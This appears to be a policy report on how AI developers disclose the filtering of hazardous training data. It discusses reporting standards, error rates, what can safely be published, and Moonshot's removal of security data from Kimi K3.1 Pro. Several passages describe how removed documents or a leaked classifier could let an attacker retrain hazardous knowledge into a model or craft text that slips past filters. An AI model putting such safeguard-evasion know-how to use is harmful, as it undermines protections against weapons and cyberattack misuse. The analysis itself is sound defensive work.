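Two of the three assessors usually scored each test independently, then all three discussed the scores and settled a few disagreements by majority vote. For lack of time, only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The assessors also sent their judgements to the companies for comment. They found some subjective judgement unavoidable, even with detailed scoring rules.

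Their totals refer to 23 criteria instead of 28. They don't explain the difference, but some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Counting each pair of alternatives once gives 23.

Of the 23, 16 were met at least partly by at least one of the three reports, including 8 that at least one report met fully. No report met the other 7, even partly. These figures combine the best parts of all three reports, and the results for individual tests were worse.

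| Report | Test or tests | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended questions about laboratory protocols | 11 | 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its two best-reported tests | 5 | 19 |

No report gave a sample question, a full account of how testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed its conclusion. For instance, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing even a redacted one, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

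One of the examples shows that a test's answer format can affect how two models compare. OpenAI tested o3 and an older model, o1, on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both scored 59%. The test's designers, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, recommend a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Similarly, if a filtered model and an unfiltered one tied on an easy test of ordinary biology, the developer might conclude that the filter had done no harm, even though a harder test could have shown a loss.

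Reed and colleagues ran into a similar problem. To show why comparisons with people are useful, they added human experts' scores to Google's results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests. But as they point out in a caption, the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so the study shows what developers disclosed without the standard but can't show whether it improves anything. Three reports from a few months of 2025 are also a small sample, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

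### Adapting STREAM to filters

Most of STREAM can be adapted to filtering, because evaluation and filtering both require defining a danger, judging a set of examples and explaining how reliable the judgements are.

| STREAM category | What a developer reports about a test | What it could report about a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The attacker and ability of concern, scores that would rule the ability in or out, a sample question | Hazard criteria, the attacker of concern, examples of removed and borderline documents |
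| Test construction and grading (9) | Number of questions, how the answer key was made, who graded and how often they agreed | Number of documents read, who labelled them and how often they agreed |
| Elicitation (3) | Model version, active safeguards, efforts to get the best performance | Training stage tested, other safeguards, efforts to restore the knowledge |
| Performance (3) | Scores, uncertainty, results under other conditions | Scores with and without filtering and at several thresholds |
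| Baseline (5) | Human experts' scores or another comparison | An unfiltered model's scores |
| Interpretation (5) | Conclusions about risk, results that would have changed them, disagreements among staff | How far the case for release depends on the filter, and what would undermine it |

Two of the existing criteria arguably already apply to filtered models. One requires a developer to state which safeguards were active during a test and whether testers tried to get around them. The examples McCaslin and colleagues give include unlearning but not data filtering. If filtering also counts as a safeguard, stating that the pretraining data was filtered would meet only the first part of this requirement. The developer would also have to say whether anyone had tried to restore the missing knowledge by further training and, for full credit, give some account of how hard they tried.

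The other criterion requires a developer, at a minimum, to report results under different conditions, such as different levels of safeguards, or admit that it didn't do the tests. A filtering standard could keep this almost word for word. Even the admission would help, because readers of most filtering claims can't tell whether the developer never compared filtered and unfiltered models or compared them and kept the results private.

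STREAM requires the developer of an open-weight model to predict how the model's performance might improve over the next 12 to 24 months as people find better ways to use it. This would also be useful in a filtering disclosure, where the prediction should cover cheaper ways of putting the filtered knowledge back and better tools for finding documents to give the model.

STREAM doesn't cover the training data that a filter changes, so a filtering disclosure would need new criteria. The two levels of credit would suit them. For the share of data removed, the minimum might be one percentage with its unit and total, and full credit might require counts of documents and tokens for each training stage and source. For hazardous documents the filter missed, the minimum might be a statement of whether anyone read a sample of the retained data, and full credit might also require the sample size and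 result. A small developer could then get some credit for an honest but limited disclosure.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) also offers a useful inventory that lists each claim separately with the kind of disclosure it needs. In its invented example, a developer makes one claim about a private set of 2,400 prompts and another about a public test. For the first claim, a confidential panel receives the prompts, the scoring rules and access to the model. The public gets a summary, which mentions three minor gaps the panel found.

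Stating claims this precisely makes errors easier to spot. In the example's second claim, training "reduces" the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. Readers can notice the mistake because both numbers are there, but they couldn't have if the claim had been only that training improved refusals.

For filtering, an inventory would give each claim its own line and its own evidence. A developer could not then use evidence that it ran a filter, for example, to support the bigger claim that the release is less dangerous.

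### Datasheets, model cards and the European template

Older documentation standards cover more of the training data, but in much less detail. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, which first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. It would state the dataset's purpose, contents and suitable uses, and describe how its creators collected and cleaned the data.

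Its questions about cleaning are close to what an outsider would need to check a filter, including whether the creators kept the raw data and whether the cleaning software is available. Anyone with both, and enough computing power, could repeat the filtering. But the proposal works best for people who publish their datasets, which commercial developers of large language models rarely do. When asked whether it cleaned the data, a developer could answer in a single sentence, much like the one in the gpt-oss card.

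*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed model cards as short documents covering a model's intended uses, its training data and its performance for different groups of people. McCaslin and colleagues call model cards the most widely adopted format for reporting on individual models, but they also found little consistency in the details that developers include about their tests. A filtering standard that specified only a heading, such as "Safety filtering of training data", would probably lead to similarly inconsistent disclosures.

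In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a "common minimal baseline" for this summary. The template's fields include the date the model went on the EU market, the types of data used (such as text or images), a list of data sources, and information on synthetic data. A developer that built its model from an earlier one must also name that model and link to its summary, if one exists, which would help readers trace a starting checkpoint.

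The template is much less useful for checking a filter. According to the European Commission, its general section describes the data "after pre-processing and before the training of the model", so it covers only the data that was kept. Readers can't work out from this what share a filter removed, particularly as the template accepts broad size bands. A developer must also describe in general terms how it removed illegal content, but most text that a hazard filter targets, such as a published virology paper, is legal. The developer could therefore complete this field properly without mentioning the hazard filter.

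*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a project that scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. One indicator in the original 2023 edition covered whether developers that filter harmful data describe the filter. It may address filtering more directly than anything else in these schemes. But each indicator was worth a single point, so a vague description could earn the same score as a full account with error rates. An index of this kind can show that a company discloses something about its filter, but it isn't designed to show whether the disclosure is good enough to check.

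### A filter as a diagnostic test

The Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy Studies (STARD), used in medical research, are a better model for reporting a filter's errors. They first appeared in 2003, and the 2015 revision lists 30 items. STARD covers studies that compare a test, such as a rapid test for an infection, with a reference standard, the best available method for finding out who has the disease.

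A hazard filter is a test of this kind, with documents in place of patients, hazardousness in place of disease, and careful reading by experts as the reference standard. Several STARD items apply almost unchanged. Researchers have to describe the test and the reference standard well enough for others to repeat them, and say whether they chose the cutoff before or after looking at the results. They state whether the people applying the reference standard knew the test result. They also publish a table of true and false positives and negatives, and give confidence intervals for their estimates.

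Another STARD item is a flow diagram that shows how many patients went through each stage and where the others dropped out. For the most lenient filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, the same information for the pretraining data would look roughly like this:

| Step | Documents |
|---|---|
| Deduplicated collection | 409.9 million |
| Passed the keyword check and stayed in | 375.4 million |
| Sent to the classifier | 34.5 million |
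| Cleared by the classifier and returned | 30.7 million |
| Removed | 3.9 million |
| Removed documents that experts labelled in a random sample | Not measured |
| Retained documents that experts labelled in a random sample | Not measured |

The last two rows show why the diagram is worth borrowing. A diagram would make this gap obvious, whereas readers of *Deep Ignorance* have to find it in the text.

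The analogy has one serious weakness, which is that every patient in a good diagnostic study normally gets both the test and the reference standard, whereas experts can read only samples of the removed and retained documents. A filtering standard would therefore have to add to STARD's four-way table the size of each group and the number of documents sampled from it. Otherwise, recall could look far better than it was.

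Sometimes an outside organisation already has a list of the material that a filter should remove. In 2024, the German non-profit LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of a dataset of links to web images. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had found links to child sexual abuse material in the original. LAION matched the dataset against lists from child-safety organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and removed 2,236 links, leaving about 5.5 billion.

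This was roughly one link in every 2.5 million, which would look trivial if given only as a share. LAION stated the exact number, named the organisations that supplied the lists and described how it found the matches. Because others supplied the lists, LAION couldn't improve its result by choosing an easier definition of what to remove. It also released the new version in a form that let people with older copies remove the same links.

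The method finds only known material, so the count doesn't show how many unlisted images remain. It would also be harder to use for dangerous knowledge, because nobody maintains an agreed list of hazardous virology documents for developers to match against, and someone can explain the same technique in completely different words. The nearest equivalent would be an independent body that keeps a private collection of hazardous documents to plant in developers' data.

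### Do checklists improve reporting?

Reviews of diagnostic studies have generally found that researchers reported more of the STARD items after the guideline appeared, but the improvement was modest and many papers still omitted many items. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to STARD, because other things changed over the same years, including journals' own rules. A filtering standard would probably lead developers to report somewhat more, but not everything it lists.

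The Transparency Index gives more direct evidence about AI companies. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and the highest score rose from 54 to 85, possibly because public scoring encouraged companies to disclose more. The average then fell to about 40 in 2025. The set of companies changed between editions, and the 2025 edition used new indicators, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

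Enforcement probably matters more than the wording of the list. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the most successful reporting checklist in machine learning may be the one that NeurIPS, a leading research conference, introduced in 2019. Researchers must complete it to present a paper there. Medical journals can likewise refuse a paper that ignores STARD. An AI company publishes its model card on its own website, usually on the day it releases the model, and no editor can reject it. A conference could require better evidence for filtering claims in research papers, as *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* proposes for safety claims generally, but its reviewers would never have seen the sentence in the gpt-oss card. Regulators, large customers and the websites that host open-weight models are better placed to require such evidence from AI companies.

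A developer could comply fully with a reporting standard and still make false statements. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a reason for stronger transparency norms, but a reporting checklist alone wouldn't have stopped Volkswagen, because it could have filled in every field with the manipulated results. A checklist makes omissions easier to notice, but someone outside the company has to repeat the measurement or inspect the records to find out whether the numbers are true.

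A long checklist could also discourage developers that currently disclose a little. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking mainly for information that a careful tester would already have, and they found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Some filtering figures, such as the threshold and the share of data removed, are similarly easy to report. Expert reading, unfiltered comparison models and attempts to restore the knowledge require additional work, so a standard should let a developer say that it didn't do them without treating the whole disclosure as worthless.

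A developer that wanted to write a filtering disclosure now could assemble most of it from existing parts.

| Reporting element | Closest existing model | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard criteria | STREAM's threat description and sample question | Rules for classifying documents, with borderline cases |
| Share of data removed | Re-LAION-5B's count of removed links | Counts in tokens, and by training stage and source |
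| Missed and wrongly removed documents | STARD's table of results, flow diagram and intervals | Sampling rates for very rare hazards |
| Tests with and without filtering | STREAM's criterion on alternative conditions, O'Brien's question about dual-use knowledge | Rules for matching the two models |
| Replacement data | O'Brien's question about harmless substitutes | Amounts, sources and repetition |
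| Effort to restore the knowledge | STREAM's criterion on getting around safeguards | Cost of the cheapest successful attack, and tests with supplied documents |
| Synthetic and distilled data | The European template's fields for synthetic data | Whether the generating model's data was filtered, and whether its output was screened |
| Mid-training and post-training | A separate datasheet for each dataset | A statement of which stages the filter covered |
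| Computation spent on filtering | None of these standards | The whole element |

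## Which details can be published without creating a hazard?

A filter works by finding dangerous text, so publishing the filter could help someone collect that text. Developers therefore have good reason to keep some details private. But most of the figures in a good disclosure are counts, error rates and test scores, which don't reveal where the dangerous text is.

| Reporting element | Safe to publish | Publishable in reduced form | Vetted reviewers only |
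|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard criteria | Topics, type of attacker, rule for borderline cases | Borderline examples | Criteria that name specific techniques |
| Data removed | Shares and counts by stage and broad type of source | List of sources | Removed documents |
| Filter design | Steps, type of classifier, computation used | Thresholds, sample of keywords | Full keyword list, trained classifier |
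| Filter errors | Precision and recall with intervals | Recall on the kinds of text the filter handles worst | Documents that the experts read |
| Tests with and without filtering | Both models' scores on safe proxy tests | Sample questions from private tests | Other private questions, unfiltered version of a highly capable model |
| Restoring the knowledge | Tokens, computation and cost | General description of the attacks | Data and settings of the best attack on a real hazard |
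| Synthetic data | Generating models, amounts, whether screened | Prompts with sensitive passages redacted | Hazardous outputs |

### The case for withholding

Much of what a hazard filter removes is already public. The WMDP team restricts access to its collection of papers on worrying biology, although the papers came from PubMed, a public database of medical research. Most of them are easy to get one at a time, so the restriction protects the selection of papers. McCaslin and colleagues warn developers that publishing test details can create "information/attention hazards". An attention hazard arises when pointing to something already public makes it easier to misuse.

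Publishing the documents a filter removed could save an attacker a lot of time. In the invented example, the filter removed 4.1% of a billion documents, and one document in 1,000 was hazardous before filtering. To find 100 hazardous documents, an attacker would have to read about 100,000 chosen at random, which would take over 3,300 hours at two minutes each. One in 43 of the removed documents is hazardous, so searching only those would take about 140 hours. If the developer also published the classifier's scores, and half of the highest-scoring documents were hazardous, the search would take less than seven hours.

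An attacker could use a set of removed documents to train the knowledge back into a model, and may not need to read any of them. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good training data to be such an attacker's main obstacle, and the removed documents are already sorted by subject. The researchers' most lenient filter removed about 3.9 million documents from the pretraining data. If these were of average length, they contain about 4.7 billion tokens, roughly 30 times as much text as the papers the researchers used in their own attacks. Much of it would be harmless, but the attacker could train on all of it.

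A trained classifier may be more useful to an attacker than the removed documents, because it can also find hazardous text the developer never collected, such as papers published later. Someone trying to get hazardous text into future training sets could use it to test drafts until one passed the filter.

These dangers grow as filters improve, because a precise filter would be a good guide to bioweapons, unlike a keyword list that flags text about a basketball tournament. The developer with the best filter therefore has the most reason to keep it secret. But a developer with a useless filter can give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell the difference.

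Commercial and legal risks also discourage disclosure. A detailed list of sources would show competitors which suppliers a developer pays and show copyright holders whether it copied their work. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. Even a list of removed documents could create legal risk, because it would show that the developer had copied documents it never trained a model on.

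### What totals and averages reveal

Aggregate figures reveal little that an attacker, a competitor or a copyright holder could use. Suppose a developer reports that it removed 4.1% of its documents and caught about 95% of the hazardous ones. An attacker learns that the web contains hazardous text and that the filter missed some of it, but could have guessed both already. A competitor learns roughly how strict the filter was, and a copyright holder learns nothing about any particular book.

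Chen and colleagues published before-and-after scores for a filter that targeted information about CBRN weapons rather than a harmless stand-in. The 33% reduction they reported seems unlikely to help anyone find a hazardous document.

Very detailed breakdowns are riskier. If a developer published the share of pages removed from each website, a site that lost 60% of its pages would stand out as a likely source of hazardous material. Grouping sites into broad types, such as forums and journals, avoids this. Similarly, reporting that the filter has low recall in one language might suggest which language to use when asking the model for help. The developer could improve the filter before publishing, or publish the lowest recall for any language and name the language only to reviewers. But hiding the name wouldn't protect the model for long, because anyone can try several languages in an afternoon.

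Breakdowns by training stage also reveal something about the data mix, which a developer may consider a trade secret. But the K2 Team, Arcee and others already publish token counts for their training data, so they evidently don't think such totals reveal too much.

### What the *Deep Ignorance* team released

O'Brien and colleagues were unusually open but withheld some details. The table draws on their paper and their collection on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets.

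| Item | Released | Held back or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 18 models, including the unfiltered one, and many intermediate checkpoints | |
| Training data | Both unfiltered collections, with about 410 million and 89 million documents | Filtered versions |
| Code | Filtering and evaluation code | |
| Figures | Removal shares, the 0.0105 threshold, precision and recall of the keyword check on test sets | |
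| Keyword list | How they built it and a random sample of 100 terms | The full list of 6,178 terms is not in the collection |
| Classifier | Base model, training settings and composition of the training set | The trained classifier is not in the collection |
| Labelling criteria | Six topics and the instructions for borderline text | Detailed criteria, redacted in the paper |
| Removed documents | Two examples from each of six sources | The rest |
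| Expert-sorted papers on worrying biology | | The WMDP team gives access on application |

The researchers say that, as a precaution, they did not release "our dataset of filtered pretraining data". That phrase could mean the documents they removed or the ones they kept, but releasing either would have revealed both, because anyone could compare it with the unfiltered collection, which is public. A list of document numbers would also have identified the removed documents, and it would have saved an attacker from running the filter, which took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

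A developer that trains on a public collection should therefore protect the retained set and any document-level scores as carefully as the removed text. The full keyword list is also sensitive, because anyone who has it can recover everything the strong filter removed, but no one can repeat the 8.42% count exactly without it.

Withholding the classifier probably gives some protection, though an attacker could build a cruder one. Training the researchers' classifier took only about 2% of the computation they spent on creating and running their filter. Good training examples are harder to get, since about 90% of the hazardous documents in the training set were papers from the restricted WMDP collection or rewritten versions of them. But an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled the other 10%, so someone without the papers could prompt a similar model to label all the examples. The protection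 depends on how much better the developer's classifier is than such a substitute.

Sharing classifiers could also improve safety, because small developers of open-weight models may not be able to afford to build good ones. In Goldman's newsletter, Stella Biderman says of the research that "having this out in public enables more people to do better." Sharing a classifier privately with other developers that filter their data would bring much of this benefit without making the classifier public.

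Restrictions can also hinder honest researchers. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP team didn't share the keywords it used to keep hazardous topics out of its general biology papers, or say which papers each test question came from. Without that information, other researchers can't easily check whether a filter removed the sources of the questions that a model trained on the filtered data got wrong.

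The researchers could release their unfiltered model because it was weaker than models already available. It answered 52.8% of the full set of WMDP biology questions correctly, while Google's smaller Gemma-3 4B answered 61.0%. They could also publish the settings for their retraining attacks, which took about 17 hours on two chips, because the attacks weren't new and the subject was a stand-in for real hazards. A company with one of the world's most capable models couldn't make either argument. It should publish the scores of its filtered and unfiltered models but keep the unfiltered one private.

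### Publishing a reduced version

Publishing a threshold without the classifier is neither very dangerous nor very informative. But anyone who has the classifier can use the threshold to see exactly how low a document must score to get through. Most readers would learn more from the share of data removed and the estimated recall at several thresholds. The developer can label these thresholds "low", "medium" and "high" in the published report and give the exact threshold values to reviewers.

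Publishing a random sample of keywords also works well. Some of the 100 published terms are ordinary biology, such as "memory B cells" and "bioinformatics", while others name particular viruses. A biologist who judged 60 of them too general could estimate, without seeing the other 6,078, that about 50% to 70% of the full list is probably also too general. A developer filtering for real hazards should have an expert check the sample before publishing it, and should state how many terms it replaced. Otherwise, readers will think the sample is random even though the developer has removed the most worrying terms.

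Publishing examples of removed documents can also create a hazard. The 12 that O'Brien and colleagues printed help show the filter's mistakes, but a filter aimed at real weapons would sometimes remove a document that nobody should reprint. If the developer leaves such documents out without saying so, readers will see mostly mistakes and think the filter is worse than it is.

Borderline examples are more useful than obvious mistakes, but harder to publish. A developer can describe a borderline document without giving its title or repeating the sensitive passage. An invented entry might read, "This paper is about growing a weakened virus for vaccines. Two of three experts called it hazardous because of one paragraph on improving yield. We kept it because the strain can't infect people." A virologist could dispute that decision without learning the method.

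O'Brien and colleagues redacted their prompts in a similar way. They left the instructions for borderline text visible but replaced the detailed list of subjects with the word "redacted". In another prompt, they removed a genuine passage about anthrax but kept the deliberately false version written to replace it. Readers can see where text was removed and what purpose it served.

A developer can describe its data sources by type and size instead of by name, such as "licensed scientific journals, about 300 billion tokens". This keeps suppliers' names private but still shows readers which sources needed the most filtering. It also prevents copyright holders from finding out whether the developer used their work. They may reasonably object, but a safety report isn't designed to settle that question, so they need a rule on copyright disclosure.

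### How to report what is missing

Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive details out of its report if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, sees them and provides a statement for the report. McCaslin and colleagues mark the kinds of detail most likely to be dangerous, but they also let developers withhold other details in the same way if they reasonably believe that publication would be against the public interest. This flexibility is sensible because nobody can predict every hazard. It lets the developer decide what counts as the public interest, but having to show the material to an independent body makes that discretion harder to abuse.

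The statement should do more than confirm that someone received the files. A public report could list each withheld item in a table like the invented example below.

| Withheld item | Reason | What the public gets | Who saw it | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed criteria | Safety: names specific techniques | Topic list and eight described borderline cases | Two virologists at a government AI institute | Consistent with the topic list, but should cover toxins more fully |
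| Full keyword list | Safety: a guide to dangerous subjects | Sample of 100 terms, 4 of them replaced | The same virologists | Too broad for general biology |
| Removed documents | Safety: could be used for retraining | Precision, with interval | The same virologists, who read 1,000 | Counted 29 hazardous documents where the developer had counted 24 |
| Trained classifier | Safety: could search other collections | Type, training data and error rates | Nobody | No outside view |
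| Names of three data suppliers | Commercial: confidentiality agreement | Types of text and token counts | Nobody | No outside view |

The virologists' criticisms make this table more believable. If a developer published only favourable conclusions, readers would wonder what else the reviewers had written. The report should therefore state whether the developer could edit the reviewers' statement, who chose and paid them, and whether they asked for anything they didn't get.

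The rows marked "nobody" are also useful because they show readers that the classifier's error rates rest on the developer's word, although the precision figure has some outside support. Writing "nobody" is better than vaguely citing "external experts" without saying how much checking they did.

Developers should give a separate reason for each detail they withhold, because safety is a respectable reason for secrecy and they will be tempted to cite it for everything. Publishing a supplier's name, for example, rarely creates a biological hazard. If a developer withholds the name because of a contract or a possible lawsuit, it should say so in its report, so that readers can decide whether that reason is good enough.

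Reviewers can examine removed documents only if the developer keeps them, and it may have its own reasons to do so. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company whose model runs only on its own servers could put dual-use knowledge in a separate database that the model consults for trusted users. Such a company would already have the removed text and rules about who could see it, and could give reviewers access under the same rules.

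## How complete are the disclosures made so far?

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveys how developers describe their training-data filtering in 55 technical reports and related papers. It focuses on filters for toxic and biased text, not weapons or hacking, but a developer can be just as vague about either kind.

They started from six public rankings of language models, chosen to cover old and new ones. From Chatbot Arena, for example, they took the 50 highest-ranked models. This gave them 47 reports. They searched each one for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "bias", read how it described its training data, and followed references to 13 more papers. (That makes 60, so they presumably merged or dropped a few.) They then sorted what they found into eight strategies. Their table covers 37 models or model families:

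- 14 appear only under strategies that select good text, such as using only Wikipedia and books or keeping web pages that resemble them;
- 9 had a toxicity classifier, a word list, a list of blocked websites or human reviewers;
- 4 relied on the developer's own safety policy;
- 10 had reports that mentioned no strategy.

The last group includes GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Reports in the other groups aren't necessarily informative either. Google's Gemini team, for instance, wrote that they "perform safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies".

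Stranisci and Hardmeier think developers have become less open. The makers of C4, a web dataset from 2020, released it both filtered and unfiltered, so anyone could see what the filter had done. Developers now rarely release their filtering scripts or results. Many still follow the format of datasheets and model cards, but fill it with very generic descriptions.

The pair also ran seven filters on samples of web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. Of the five filters that targeted toxic language, the strictest removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and the most lenient removed 0.13%, a 32-fold difference. A developer using either filter could say that it had removed toxic content.

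### Five disclosures, graded

Nobody seems to have done a survey of this size for hazard filtering, so the table below grades five disclosures. "Reported" means outsiders have enough information to check or dispute the point, leaving aside details that would be dangerous to publish. "Partly" means the developer gave some useful information but left a gap that could change a reader's conclusion.

| Element | Chen and colleagues (Anthropic) | *Deep Ignorance* | Evo 2 | gpt-oss | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
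|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of disclosure | Research | Research | Model release | Model release | Model release |
| Hazard criteria | Partly | Reported | Reported | Partly | Partly |
| Share of data removed | Absent | Reported | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Missed and wrongly removed documents | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Tests with and without filtering | Reported | Reported | Partly | Absent | Partly |
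| Effort to restore the knowledge | Absent | Reported | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Training stages covered | Reported | Reported | Reported | Partly | Partly |
| Synthetic and distilled data | Absent | Partly | Not applicable | Absent | Absent |

The two research papers disclose more than the two company releases, neither of which fully reports any element. Disclosure was easier for O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered for a harmless stand-in and had no product to protect. But Chen and colleagues studied real CBRN content with Anthropic and still published a comparison of paired models, so commercial secrecy doesn't rule out publishing one. Neither paper estimates how much hazardous text its filter missed in the actual training data.

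Evo 2's developers excluded "viruses that infect eukaryotes" from the genome model's training data. Their criteria count as "reported" because anyone can apply that rule, and the share removed counts as "partly" reported because an outsider could estimate it from public databases. They tested the finished model on the excluded viruses but had no unfiltered version to compare it with.

Some of these grades are debatable. OpenAI gets "partly" for its criteria because it named biosecurity and CBRN, but a stricter grader could mark the criteria as absent. It also gets "partly" for restoring the knowledge, because its staff trained gpt-oss further, as an attacker might, but didn't measure how much training it would take to bring back what the filters had removed. Like STREAM scores, the grades measure openness, not how well a filter worked.

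Moonshot gets as many "partly" grades as OpenAI, but one of them is for a comparison of its model with and without the filtering, which OpenAI didn't provide.

### What Moonshot did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects.

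According to Maier's summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot reported that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. The company traced this to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It says it removed both for the open release and kept general coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the result on xdev-bench-hard, its own unpublished test. The tasks involve recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution, which means making the program run any code the attacker chooses.

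Most of the scores come from Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The figure for GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, comes from Moonshot's score table, which IT之家 reprinted in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |
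| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is an inference from the scores. Each of the five scores matches a whole number of tasks solved out of 21. If the test has fewer than 150 tasks, only 21 or a multiple of 21 would produce these percentages. With 42 tasks, all five models would have to have solved an even number, which is possible but unlikely.

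If there were 21 tasks, the released version, with the data removed, solved two fewer than the other version. That difference is too small to show that the removal had an effect. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the effect runs from a loss of about 32 percentage points to a gain of about 13. Both versions presumably attempted the same tasks, which allows a more sensitive comparison, but it wouldn't help much here. If the removal had no effect and the versions differed on only two tasks, the released version would still do worse on both a quarter of the time. Even with 63 tasks, the 95% interval would include zero.

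The rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro is much more certain. Going from 7 tasks to 17 is very unlikely to be chance, and Moonshot also reports a higher score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of Chrome flaws. It gives K3.1 Pro 74.7%, compared with about 32% for K3 in July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Different people ran the two tests, probably with different settings, but those differences would need to have a large effect to account for the whole gap.

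### How large was the reduction?

Taking Moonshot's scores at face value, the released version solved 9.5 percentage points fewer tasks, or about 10% fewer. It also failed twice as often, on 19% of tasks instead of 9.5%. A third way to express the effect is as a share of the improvement over K3:

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 17%.

So the data removal prevented about a sixth of the improvement, and the other five-sixths is in the weights that Moonshot released.

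Allowing three attempts may also make the versions look more alike than they are. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a model that solved 90.5% of tasks within three attempts would solve about 54% on the first, and one that solved 81.0% would solve about 43%. The gap would be about 12 points, compared with the published 9.5. But on the same assumptions, the released version would need only four or five attempts to match the other's three-attempt score. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are rough, but an attacker who can run the model repeatedly loses less by using the released version than single-attempt scores would suggest.

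Maier concludes that offensive ability comes from general training data and that removing security data has a limited effect. This is plausible because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot deliberately kept the coding tasks that teach it. But the scores would look the same if the filter had missed most of the security data. Moonshot hasn't published an estimate of what the filter missed, or even the share it removed, so outsiders can't tell whether filtering in general does little to limit hacking ability or Moonshot's filter was poor.

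Readers also can't tell which removal mattered. Removing security tasks from reinforcement learning may have caused nearly all of the effect and the mid-training filter none, or the reverse. Moonshot could have separated the two effects by training another version with only the mid-training data removed. It's also unclear whether Moonshot replaced the removed tasks, so the released version may just have been trained on fewer tasks.

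A fuller comparison would include ordinary coding scores for both versions. Moonshot's table gives dozens of general scores for the released model but none for the version without the data removal. If filtering didn't lower ordinary coding scores, Moonshot could reasonably filter more strictly next time. A large drop would help explain why the company didn't filter more strictly this time.

### What was already in Kimi K3

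Both versions started from Kimi K3, so the comparison measures only the effect of data that Moonshot left out afterwards.

A general collection of web text contains vulnerability reports, security blogs and published attack code unless the developer removes them. Moonshot described removals from mid-training and reinforcement learning, but nothing in its announcement suggests that it also removed such material from K3's pretraining data. The removals it described don't explain K3's low hacking scores in July, because they were for K3.1 Pro.

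K3 certainly had some knowledge of the subject, since the British and American institutes found in July that it could partly complete many ExploitBench tasks. According to TechInformed, it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20. K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's own test, which also requires arbitrary code execution. This suggests that Moonshot's tasks are easier or that Moonshot got better performance from the model. Either way, the 81.0% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often K3.1 Pro would break into real systems.

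It's also unclear how a post-trained version of K3 could have had different mid-training data, since mid-training normally comes before post-training. Moonshot may have gone back to a checkpoint of K3 from before mid-training, or it may have put the finished K3 through another round of mid-training. IT之家 reports that Moonshot replaced some of K3's attention layers, the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another, with a type that needs less computation on long texts. A developer would usually have to train a model on a lot more text after such a change, so another round seems more likely. If there was another round, any security-related text from K3's original mid-training also shaped K3.1 Pro.

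Moonshot did not say which checkpoint it started from, which leaves the scope of "removed from mid-training" unclear. The phrase covers the whole stage if Moonshot went back to the earlier checkpoint, but only the new data if it added a round.

### Moonshot's reasons

Moonshot doesn't claim that K3.1 Pro is harmless. According to The Indian Express, the company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also argues that open models help defenders, because more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that hardly anyone checks. Maier reports that Moonshot also said in the announcement that such capabilities should spread gradually, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months.

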